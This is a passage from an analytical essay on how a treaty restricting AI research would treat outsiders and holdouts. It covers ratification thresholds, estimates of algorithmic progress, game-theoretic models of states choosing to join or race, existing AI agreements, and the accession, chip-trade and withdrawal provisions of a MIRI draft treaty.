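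Rivals can avoid this problem by joining at the same time. Britain and France ratified the test ban jointly in 1998, and the United States and China joined the Paris Agreement on the same day in 2016. Johnson suggests that India and Pakistan may need to do the same. She also warned in 2009 that Pakistan might demand major concessions, because it was angry that the United States had offered nuclear trade to India alone.

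A holdout gains by waiting if the other states need it to join, can offer it something, and cannot penalize it for the delay. All three conditions applied to Russia and the Kyoto Protocol after 2001. Drafters can weaken a holdout's position by setting the threshold low enough that no single state is essential, as in the Paris Agreement, but the treaty may then enter into force without an important state.

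### When every capable state is needed

This drawback is usually acceptable for climate change, but not when one state can undo the work of the rest. As in the weakest-effort example, the others would then lose by going ahead without that state, so their threat not to start until it joins is believable. A treaty that a single state could defeat should therefore require every such state to join before its burdensome restrictions begin.

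A ratification threshold based on share of world capacity is a poor way to ensure that every state able to develop a banned technology joins before the treaty enters into force. If the smallest state able to develop it alone has 5 per cent of the world's capacity, the threshold must be above 95 per cent to guarantee that it joins. Every other state with 5 per cent or more can then block entry into force too, whether or not it could develop the technology. Requiring ratification by a short list of capable states is better, provided the parties can revise the list as capabilities spread. But a short list alone would not have brought the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force, because only Britain and France, of the eight states that China, Russia and Britain wanted to bind, have ratifications in place today.

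The strict threshold should therefore apply only to the restrictions. Monitoring, shared research on verification and controls on supplying outsiders can start with a few willing states, much as the test ban's monitoring network did. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, set a very demanding threshold but let each state waive it for itself. Mexico and many others did so, and the treaty bound them from the end of the 1960s. Brazil and Chile ratified without a waiver and remained unbound until 1994, the year their neighbour Argentina joined. With a similar waiver, states with little to fear from a rival could start at once, while more cautious ones could commit conditionally.

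The treaty also needs a deadline, after which the states that have ratified can vote to go ahead with milder rules or abandon the treaty. Otherwise one government could keep them waiting for decades. Even with a deadline, this design only helps states that would accept the restrictions if their rivals did. If a state expects to gain more from developing the technology than from nobody developing it, making its membership essential gives it a veto.

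## What a state could gain by staying outside a treaty restricting AI research

Whether a government would use such a veto depends on what it could gain outside the treaty. A treaty restricting AI research would prohibit or supervise some work on algorithms, training methods and chips. Most proposals aim to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. No such treaty exists, so the evidence comes from the pace of AI research and from models of how states might choose.

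### Saving costs, hosting laboratories and racing

The most ordinary reason to stay out is to avoid the expense and effort of complying. Parties would have to register their AI chips, admit inspectors to data centres, close some research programmes and monitor countries outside the treaty. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a treaty to halt work towards superintelligence, expects small countries to hesitate most to join, because compliance would be expensive relative to their economies and they have little intelligence-gathering capacity of their own.

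Each state that stays out also makes membership more expensive for those that join. Ten members sharing a monitoring bill of 100 would pay 10 each. If five of them stayed out and monitoring each outsider added 5 to the bill, the remaining five would pay 25 each.

A state that stays out only to avoid these costs is a free rider. It does little harm itself as long as it has no advanced AI programme, but restricted research can move there.

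Some states outside the treaty might welcome research the treaty restricts. A company that could no longer do certain work at home might open a laboratory abroad, and its researchers might follow. The host would gain investment, skilled jobs and expertise, and its firms could undercut competitors that had to pay for compliance. The MIRI team points out that such firms would keep the profits if they succeeded but would not pay for the damage if a superintelligence escaped control. The host country would similarly collect all the tax but bear only part of the risk. Its government could have reason to host the laboratory even if it did not want superintelligence or think the laboratory could build it.

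Other governments might want the lead for themselves, and it is easier to win when the front runners have stopped. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They expect the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere. Racing is the most dangerous of these motives because, as in the weakest-effort case, one success could undo everyone else's restraint. It is also the hardest to offset with payments, because paying for inspections might bring in a small country but would mean little to a government that expected to win.

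### Why research is hard to confine

A research result has to be found only once. Any laboratory that learns of it can use it, and nobody can take it back. By contrast, each additional nuclear warhead requires more plutonium or uranium, and making more steel usually requires burning more fuel. In *The Closing Window* (2026), a MIRI study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Peter Barnett rates continued progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, but the spread of untracked chips as only difficult to reverse.

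Trained models are easy to copy too. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it. The largest models that anyone can download take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many machines. Inspectors can watch engineers dismantle a warhead, but nobody yet knows how to prove that no copies of a model remain.

AI research also depends on relatively few people. The MIRI team fears that if even a handful of leading researchers moved to a state outside the treaty, that state's programme would benefit disproportionately. Barnett also sees the small number of researchers as an advantage for the treaty, because a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed. This helps more against a party that cheats than against a state outside the treaty, which can recruit openly.

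Leakage is harder to stop with an import ban for AI than it was for CFCs, because even if parties to a treaty refused to buy an outsider's AI services, the outsider's own army and companies could still use them.

A halt would also deprive outsiders of new results to learn from. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that learns partly from its own research and partly by picking up the leader's results. After the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to pick up. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader, so it takes twelve months to draw level. But the 81 per cent figure comes from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it for any real country.

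### How fast the need for computing power falls

Better algorithms and training data reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability, so a treaty that limits large collections of chips grows weaker every year if research continues anywhere. Many writers in 2025 assumed that this requirement fell by a factor of three a year, a figure from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gave a range of two to six, also from a 2024 study.

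The newest estimate, from October 2026, is a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli (2026) reached it in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* by combining four earlier estimates. It is close to the older figure, but it mainly describes the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar factor of about three by tracking the prices of freely available models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

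Estimates for training a model are often higher, and they matter more for deciding how large a group of chips a treaty must find. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the factor at about six, but its estimates for separate families of models ranged from one to fifty. In February 2026 Anson Ho, writing in *The least understood driver of AI progress* for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, guessed ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure was between two and fifty. He warned that his guess might change from day to day. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the model that had reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and got a factor of about sixty.

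The table gives the time each rate would take to cut the need for chips a hundredfold, for example from 100,000 chips to 1,000.

| Yearly factor | Source | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Tadepalli, low end | 11 years |
| 2.5 | Tadepalli, central | 5 years |
| 3 | The 2024 study | 4.2 years |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 2 years |
| 60 | MIRI Technical Governance Team | 1.1 years |

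An outsider would probably progress more slowly than most of these rates suggest. The rates come from a period when rich companies in several countries were looking for improvements, and a treaty would stop most of that work. An outsider with few chips might also gain less from each discovery. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared an older type of model with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In one comparison that Ho reports, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older model at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with thirty times the computing power. At very small scales, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a twentyfold gain, less than the gain from better hardware.

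Ho finds this evidence suggestive but limited, because the experiments used tiny models and the paper extended the results to models that need about 100,000 times as much computing power. He thinks most of the progress may have come from better data. That would help a state outside the treaty, which could use distillation, or training a new model on the answers of an existing one. One early distilled model kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with 3 per cent of the computing power. Even if the treaty's parties stopped making better models, the outsider could still train on the answers of their existing ones.

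### The American lead over China

The temptation to race also depends on who is ahead. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might be gone. But a government assessment, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models got past step 28.

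The newest estimate, from 27 November, is that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as their makers struggle with export controls and a crackdown on distillation (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* had earlier reported a much smaller gap, from a study by Mozilla. Estimates depend on the test, but most fall between four and nine months. If the United States paused alone, it would therefore lose its lead quickly, although Gan's model suggests that China might need longer than the measured gap to catch up.

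### An entry decision in numbers

Suppose a leading state can either join a treaty along with its main rival or race against it. It values joining at 1, winning the race at 1.5, losing it at 0.2 and a catastrophe at 0. If the race does not end in catastrophe, the state has an 80 per cent chance of winning. With a risk of catastrophe c, racing is worth

(1 − c) × (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.2) = (1 − c) × 1.24

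At a risk of 20 per cent, racing is worth 0.992, so the state slightly prefers to join. At 5 per cent, racing is worth 1.178, so the state races. The break-even risk is 1 − 1/1.24, or about 19 per cent.

The answer changes a good deal with the chance of winning.

| Chance of winning | Value of racing with no risk of catastrophe | Risk above which the state joins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | Joins at any risk |
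| 70% | 1.11 | 10% |
| 80% | 1.24 | 19% |
| 90% | 1.37 | 27% |
| 95% | 1.435 | 30% |

The rival, with only a 20 per cent chance of winning, gets at most 0.46 from a race and would join the treaty at any level of risk. This leaves room for a bargain. At a 5 per cent risk, the rival would get 1 from the treaty and about 0.44 from racing. If it could give the leader concessions worth 0.18, the leader would do slightly better by joining, and the rival would still have 0.82.

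The bargain is harder to keep if each state expects the other to stop anyway. A state that stays out might have a 95 per cent chance of winning if its rival has stopped. At a 20 per cent risk, racing would then be worth 1.148, so even a state that preferred a treaty to an open race would rather be the only one racing. The parties could remove this temptation by resuming the race when they saw an outsider racing, but only if they noticed in time.

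### Two models of an AI agreement

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a similar calculation. Their report is about chips with built-in devices that could prove how their owners use them. Two powers have an agreement, and each can secretly break it to get a head start. Once the other finds out, both race. The agreement holds if

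W × (1 − d) × p < 1

where W is the value of winning compared with keeping the agreement, d is the risk of catastrophe, and p is the chance that the state that breaks the agreement first will win. With W at 1.5 and d at 10 per cent, the agreement holds if p is below 74 per cent. Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection could keep it below that level, because the other side would soon join the race.

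They apply the same condition to joining. A leader is more likely to win, but they argue that even one with an 80 per cent chance might join, given plausible values. With the values in their own example, however, racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, which is more than 1, so that leader would stay out. It would join only if it put the risk above about 17 per cent or cared less about winning. They suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to a leader that would otherwise stay out.

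The result depends heavily on the value of W, which Aarne and Petrie set at 1.5 as a compromise. They say W could be from 2 to 10 if a state valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount. If W were 2, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would race unless it put the risk above 37.5 per cent. They also score defeat by a rival as 0, the same as a catastrophe, and admit that this is probably unrealistic. A state that thinks it could tolerate losing has less reason to fear a race, which is why the break-even risk in the earlier example is 19 per cent instead of 17.

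Gan's model adds the cost of inspections and the passage of time. A leader and a follower six months behind can pause together or race, and each can break a pause in secret. One country's payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without inspections, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. A country that secretly breaks the pause gains 0.7 if it succeeds, but if inspectors catch it in time, the other country resumes its research and the violator loses 1.5. A 32 per cent chance of detection is therefore enough to deter a violation, but a country that tried anyway at that detection rate would succeed about two times in three.

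At the start of the pause, a secret programme would need twelve months to catch up with the paused leader, and inspectors have to find it before then. Both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, so a programme that starts later catches up sooner. One started two years into the pause would need less than six months. Inspections must therefore become more intensive as the pause continues, and eventually they cost more than the pause is worth.

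With the main parameter values in Gan's model, the agreement can last until month 18.9. If both countries also do the same amount of safety research, the pause becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of inspections extends the pause to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement. The AI Futures Project, whose plan Gan set out to test, wants a five-year pause.

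Agreements are harder between near equals. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and no agreement could start unless monitoring cost less than the standard assumption; at half that cost, one could start. Selling China more chips could therefore make an agreement harder to sustain, even if the measured American lead stayed the same.

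Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, and the dates change a great deal with them. In one variant, a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. The leader would then be too afraid to restart if it caught the follower cheating, so its threat would not be believable until safety research had made a race less deadly. In that case the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the risk is 28 per cent, the agreement fails almost at once. The general point that growing computing power shortens the time for detection is more dependable than any of these dates. In the model, that time would not shrink if the treaty also stopped the stock of computing power from growing.

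Neither model covers a state that refuses to join while the others go ahead with an agreement. In Gan's game, both countries race if the follower turns down the agreement. Aarne and Petrie's model also has only two players. The models therefore help explain when the United States and China might agree, but they are little help in predicting what a third country would do after those two had stopped.

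### Would a state that accepts the risk restrain itself?

Scher and colleagues argue that restraint is in every state's own interest, because a superintelligence that escaped human control would not spare the country that built it. A state that stayed outside the treaty and won the race would therefore gain nothing. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that governments already take strict precautions against far smaller risks, such as those in the nuclear industry. They expect most governments to join once they understand the danger.

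In the example, however, a leader that put the risk at 10 per cent would still race, because racing would be worth 1.116. The example scores extinction as 0 and losing as 0.2, which makes extinction only slightly worse than losing. If extinction counted as −1, the break-even risk would fall from 19 to 11 per cent, and at −5 it would be about 4 per cent. Most people would surely rate extinction as far worse than losing, which supports Scher and colleagues. But leaders who expect losing to end their country's independence may see a smaller difference.

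Governments would also have to agree on the size of the risk, and experts disagree about it. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and 38 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent. A government could cite a respected source for a figure above or below 19 per cent.

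Disagreement about the risk makes a race more likely than the average estimate suggests. Suppose five capable states put the risk at 5, 15, 25, 30 and 40 per cent. The average is 23 per cent, above the break-even level, but the two states with the lowest estimates would still stay out and race. They are also the most likely to have underestimated the danger. The MIRI team likewise expects that if only some states join, cautious countries will slow down while reckless ones go ahead.

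A government can also accept that AI is dangerous in general but trust its own developers. If it thinks that its companies would run a 5 per cent risk and its rival's a 30 per cent risk, winning looks safer. Its advice may come largely from its own companies, whose leaders, as Barnett notes, tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI. So Scher and colleagues are probably right about a government that accepts that its own programme is highly risky, but this is harder to accept than a high risk from AI in general.

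### Do outsiders without chips matter?

The MIRI team thinks that most outsiders would matter little because they could not get enough advanced chips. Making these chips depends on ASML's machines and on very few companies. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and three Korean and American companies dominate the memory they need. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, no outsider could build competitive chips, and the chips outsiders already had would wear out. The team accepts that better algorithms could eventually cancel the parties' advantage, but expects that a country with few chips would need many years to achieve this.

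This argument is convincing for most countries, at least for now. A state with a few thousand ageing chips could still avoid the cost of membership or host some researchers, but it could not train a leading model in any reasonable time. The argument does not cover countries that already have large data centres when the treaty starts, and the MIRI team itself considers it vital that they join.

"Many years" may be too optimistic. If the need for computing power kept falling tenfold a year, a hundredfold disadvantage would disappear in two years, or in five at Tadepalli's central rate. Barnett also warns that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, although most chips are in large American data centres, and that smuggling makes some chips hard to trace. If anyone trained a dangerous model and it leaked, an outsider would need only a few chips to run it. Countries with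 few chips are therefore a small concern only if the treaty starts before such a model exists and keeps research outside the treaty slow.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. Epoch AI's collection of findings, *AI software progress*, includes a study of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The people working on Codex completed a very demanding piece of code on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025, and on about 8 per cent a year later. Tadepalli cites measurements by the testing organisation METR of the longest tasks that AI models complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

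This changes what a country needs for a research programme. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts automated researchers as

N = K × C^γ

where K is the computing power used to run AI models, C is how capable the models are, and γ is how much capability counts. If γ is 1, doubling either the computing power or the capability doubles the research workforce. A state with large data centres and a good model could then have a strong research programme without attracting many famous scientists.

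People still matter while there are tasks that AI cannot do, because those tasks hold up the rest. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a share α of research tasks, L human researchers can achieve at most as much as

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

researchers without AI, however many chips they have. Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another, and Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. Take a state with 100 researchers and unlimited chips, and a rival with 1,000 researchers and no AI help. If AI can do half the tasks, the 100 researchers can match at most about 590, so the rival is still ahead. If AI can do 90 per cent, they can match more than 36,000. With σ at zero, the lowest value Tadepalli considers, the two figures are only 200 and 1,000. The balance still moves towards chips, but much more slowly.

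Hosting foreign researchers would help a state outside the treaty most while AI can do only part of the work. A few people who can do the remaining tasks would be extremely valuable to a country with plenty of chips. As AI takes over more tasks, a stolen model could replace much of the staff, and computing power would limit how many copies could work at once. Barnett warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would then be far less effective. Inspectors could miss most of the research even if they interviewed every leading scientist in a country.

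Automated research might also help an outsider that could no longer buy chips. Better algorithms let the same chips run more automated researchers, which may then find further improvements. In Tadepalli's simulations, this kept progress accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people 49 per cent of the time, though he stresses that the data are too poor to treat this figure as a probability. His model also leaves out the chips needed to train new models and run experiments, which an outsider under an embargo would be short of. Phil Trammell adds, in a July 2026 report in Epoch AI's collection, that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results. An outsider with few chips therefore seems unlikely to overtake the parties this way, but one with large data centres might be able to try without foreign scientists.

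## How AI agreements and draft treaties treat outsiders

The AI agreements governments have signed so far barely limit research, so a state gives up little by joining. Proposals to stop work towards superintelligence would require far more of their parties. Their drafters have had to decide what outsiders may buy, what newcomers would gain and how a party could leave.

### Agreements that already exist

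The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Its parties must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention is open for signature by Council of Europe members, the European Union and the other countries that helped draft it, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Any other state can be invited to join only after the convention takes effect, and every party must agree to the invitation, as with the Budapest Convention. China did not help draft the convention, so any single party could block its invitation.

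The United States signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on the first day. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025 and Albania in June 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The European Union, which is not a Council of Europe member, ratified on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The database lists no effective date for the EU, which suggests that too few states have ratified.

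China has promoted a different body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) that the founding agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental organisation. Twenty-nine states signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries among them. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported that eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July.

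The news agency Xinhua reported 38 founding members by November, so states that signed after the ceremony did not lose founder status by waiting. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, making China the first signatory to do so (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). The other founding members are not yet parties.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, studied the organisation's proposed design a month before the signing. They describe it as open to any sovereign state, with no test of the applicant's values or political system. They compared it with fourteen other AI bodies, laws and declarations, and scored each one's priorities as

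orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The Chinese-led organisation scored +2 and the Council of Europe convention −1.5. Across the fifteen cases, bodies that choose members by their values tended to stress rights and safety, while bodies open to everyone were more likely to stress sovereignty and development. The comparison is a little uneven because Guey and colleagues had only a founding statement for the Chinese-led organisation but finished legal texts for several of the others. They also found that the Chinese-led organisation had almost no operating structure and had not settled who would pay or who would make decisions.

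A call for international control of frontier AI (the most capable systems) followed in September 2026. Neither the United States nor China had joined it when it launched.

### Why these memberships predict little

The Council of Europe convention generally does not apply to research on AI systems that are not yet available for use. It would therefore not prevent a company from training a much more capable model in a party's territory, as long as the company's tests did not threaten anyone's rights. The convention also excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. According to China's foreign ministry, the Chinese-led organisation is meant to focus on practical cooperation and on building skills in developing countries. Developing countries have good reason to want this kind of help.

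Suppose membership of such a body brings a government benefits worth 2 and costs it 1. The government would join whether it was willing to pay 10 to prevent superintelligence or nothing at all, so its signature does not show how much it values prevention. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom illustrated this problem with an orchestra that plays easy pieces. The lack of a signature can also be hard to interpret, because a state that has not signed the Council of Europe convention may not have been invited to.

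Georgia has signed both agreements, so they probably do not make heavy and conflicting demands. The United States and China, however, have signed different ones. A treaty restricting AI research would need both countries, and they have not yet joined the same binding AI agreement, even when membership required little of them.

### A draft with no way in

The most detailed proposal for a research treaty is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues. It draws on arms treaties, as did *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier proposal for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

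Scher and colleagues hope that almost every state will join, and MIRI's *Summary* presents the draft as an agreement between the United States and China "to be later joined by other nations". But none of the draft's fifteen articles sets out how a state would join, or how many states must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Under Article 15 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a newcomer would need the consent of every existing party, unless the negotiating states had agreed otherwise. Consent would be easy to get from two parties, but if there were fifty, any of them could block a newcomer over an unrelated quarrel, as Italy blocked India from the Missile Technology Control Regime.

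The omission is easy to fix, since Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration and leave many details to later annexes. An open accession clause like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty would suit their aims. The clause would need conditions, because joining would make it much easier for a state to buy AI chips. A sensible condition would require a new party to declare its data centres and admit inspectors before its first chip purchase.

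The deadlines also need to change for states that join late. Each party must find its large groups of chips and bring them into declared facilities within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Taken literally, this rule means that a state joining in the third year would already have missed the deadline. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoids this problem by counting a latecomer's time to conclude an inspection agreement from the day that state begins talks with inspectors.

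Taiwan could not easily join because the UN Secretary-General does not accept its treaty instruments. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty and accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The drafters would also have to exempt Taiwan from the trade rules for outsiders. Otherwise, parties would normally refuse to sell chipmaking machines to Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips.

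An appendix describes a possible path for other countries, in which the agreement grows in stages. The United States and China would begin by tracking chips and telling each other about large training runs. Other governments could then voluntarily disclose their own data centres in the same format and invest in shared research before anyone signed a full treaty. This would give a hesitant government some experience of what membership involves.

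### Two states with all the votes

Article III of the draft puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. They must agree on every decision. Below the council, a technical body tracks chips and updates the rules, and either country can veto its decisions. The two countries can also amend the agreement for all parties. The other parties may suggest amendments, which the council can ignore. The council may invite some of these parties to its debates.

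A state that joined the AI agreement late would have to accept whatever the United States and China later agreed, which is a lot to ask. A state that joins the Montreal Protocol also accepts some future decisions in advance, but it can vote on them.

Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and that a small council can change the rules quickly as the technology changes. They expect that other states with leverage might bargain for a seat, although MIRI's summary describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of these two. They also cite as a model the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, which oversees nuclear inspections and has 35 members.

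The agreement needs both powers, which justifies giving each a veto but not denying everyone else a vote on amendments. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply machines and memory that the chip controls depend on, so they could reasonably refuse to join until they had a say. A small country has no such leverage and would have to trust the two powers not to loosen the limits for themselves. Requiring a majority of the other parties to approve amendments, while keeping the two vetoes, would meet much of this objection. It would slow permanent changes, but the head of the technical body could still make urgent ones, which last thirty days without the council's approval.

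Inspections raise a similar difficulty. Any party may request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but the council must approve it by consensus, so the United States or China could block a search of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. To compensate, the draft has the two powers run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the technical body learns. That may reassure them about each other, but it does much less for Brazil or India, which would have given up their own research without being able to check that the two powers had stopped theirs.

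Under the draft, only council members pay for the regular budget. A smaller member with no advanced AI programme would therefore not share the central costs of monitoring, though it would still have to police its own territory.

### Chips for parties, and what outsiders keep

Article VI rewards membership through trade in chips. Parties can normally sell AI chips to one another, as long as the technical body tracks them. The council must approve each sale of chipmaking equipment, because a machine can produce chips for many years and a state might join, build up an industry and then leave. Parties would normally refuse to sell chips or equipment to outsiders.

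Parties also need authorisation to sell outsiders any advanced non-AI chip, and the draft defines an advanced chip as one made with 28-nanometre technology or better. This includes the main processors in modern phones and laptops and many chips in cars. Staying out would hurt far more than losing AI chips alone if the technical body often refused permission, but the threat would be small if it usually granted it. The draft does not specify how readily permission would be given, so an outsider could not tell how large the penalty was.

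An outsider could also rent chips in a party's data centre over the internet. The parties would monitor these chips, so the outsider could not use them for banned training, but it could still run ordinary AI services. Scher and colleagues mention that the parties could cut off this access. Leaving it open has a safety benefit, because a country that can rent the chips it needs has less reason to build its own supply, but it also has less reason to join.

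Article VII allows a party to keep using its AI chips if it accepts continuous monitoring. The rule applies to any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors check that the owners are running existing models, not training large new ones. If the inspectors cannot be sure, the owners must switch the chips off. Military and intelligence sites can have less intrusive checks, which Scher and colleagues admit other parties might see as unfair.

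The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. At the same rate, an outsider with 1,000 H100s could reach the upper limit in about 12 days. One such run would not produce a superintelligence, because they deliberately set this limit below the computing power used for leading models in 2025. But an outsider would need only a small stock of chips to do training that every party had given up.

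A state that already owns chips can keep using them outside the agreement, without inspectors. Joining mainly gives it the right to replace them. If a fifth of an outsider's chips wear out each year, about half are left after three years. But if better algorithms meanwhile cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year, the remaining chips can do eight times as much as the original stock could. The outsider can do more each year as long as its algorithms improve by more than 25 per cent a year, so the chip ban depends heavily on the research ban.

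The MIRI Technical Governance Team has suggested further inducements. Parties could refuse to buy AI services from non-member countries, which would stop companies there from undercutting competitors that follow the rules. Poorer members could get technical help and use the coalition's computers for socially useful work, with richer members covering part of their costs. These measures would make joining considerably more attractive, but the draft's articles do not promise any of them. Most developing countries stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until its parties turned a vague promise of help into a fund.

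### Research that parties may not assist

Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make compliance with the agreement harder to verify. This includes research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips and ways to make them. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing diseases, remains unrestricted. The technical body decides which restricted research the parties must ban and which they may allow under supervision.

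Parties may not help with banned research anywhere, which means they cannot fund, host, teach or publish it, or supply tools for it. Scher and colleagues wrote this list with projects split across countries in mind, such as a company in one country hiring a researcher in a second to operate chips in a third. If the researcher's country has not joined the agreement, the other two governments must still each stop the part of the work that falls under their control.

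This closes the easiest route for moving research abroad, because an American or Chinese company could not legally pay for a laboratory in an outside state. It has less effect on a project that an outsider's own government pays for and runs on its own chips. Such a project would still need researchers, and the home country's police may be unable to arrest those who have already emigrated. The MIRI team wants researchers to face possible arrest if they move abroad to continue banned work. It also wants the parties to pay former AI developers to do safer research, so that outsiders would have to offer more to attract them.

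There is a good precedent for paying AI researchers not to take their skills abroad. In 1994 the United States, Russia and other governments opened a centre in Moscow that gave former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work, partly so that they would not sell their skills to other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. Paying all 5,000 an average of $1 million a year would cost $5 billion, which the large economies could easily afford. The very best might want much more, and a government that expected to win the AI race could outbid almost any salary. Money would probably keep most researchers from leaving, but the few who left could matter a great deal.

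The ban on publishing may be more useful, because it would deny outsiders the new results they learn from. They would still have everything already public, including downloadable models.

### How much notice a leaver should give

Under Article XV, a party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must send its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment to places the council approves, or destroy them. Finke recommends four months' notice and no surrender of hardware. Both proposals fall within the range of earlier treaties.

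| Agreement or proposal | Notice before leaving |
|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days |
| Finke | 4 months |
| START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear arms | 6 months |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months, with surrender of hardware |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years |

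The two AI proposals differ because they guard against different dangers. Finke worries about an outsider that buys enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. His four-month period matches the fastest data-centre construction so far, although the quickest schedule for a gigawatt data centre is 12 months. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI. Scher and colleagues worry more about a party that leaves in order to race, since the parties would own most of the world's AI chips.

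If an outsider starts building on 1 January and a party detects this and gives notice of withdrawal the same day, the party is free on 1 May under Finke's rule, about when the outsider could finish. Under the institute's draft, the party stays bound until the following January, and by then it has no large groups of chips. The draft thus gives a party no lawful way to race an outsider on its own. The parties must stop the outsider, or the council must raise the limits for everyone. The United States and China could do either without anyone leaving if they agreed about the danger, but if they disagreed, one of them might break the agreement rather than wait.

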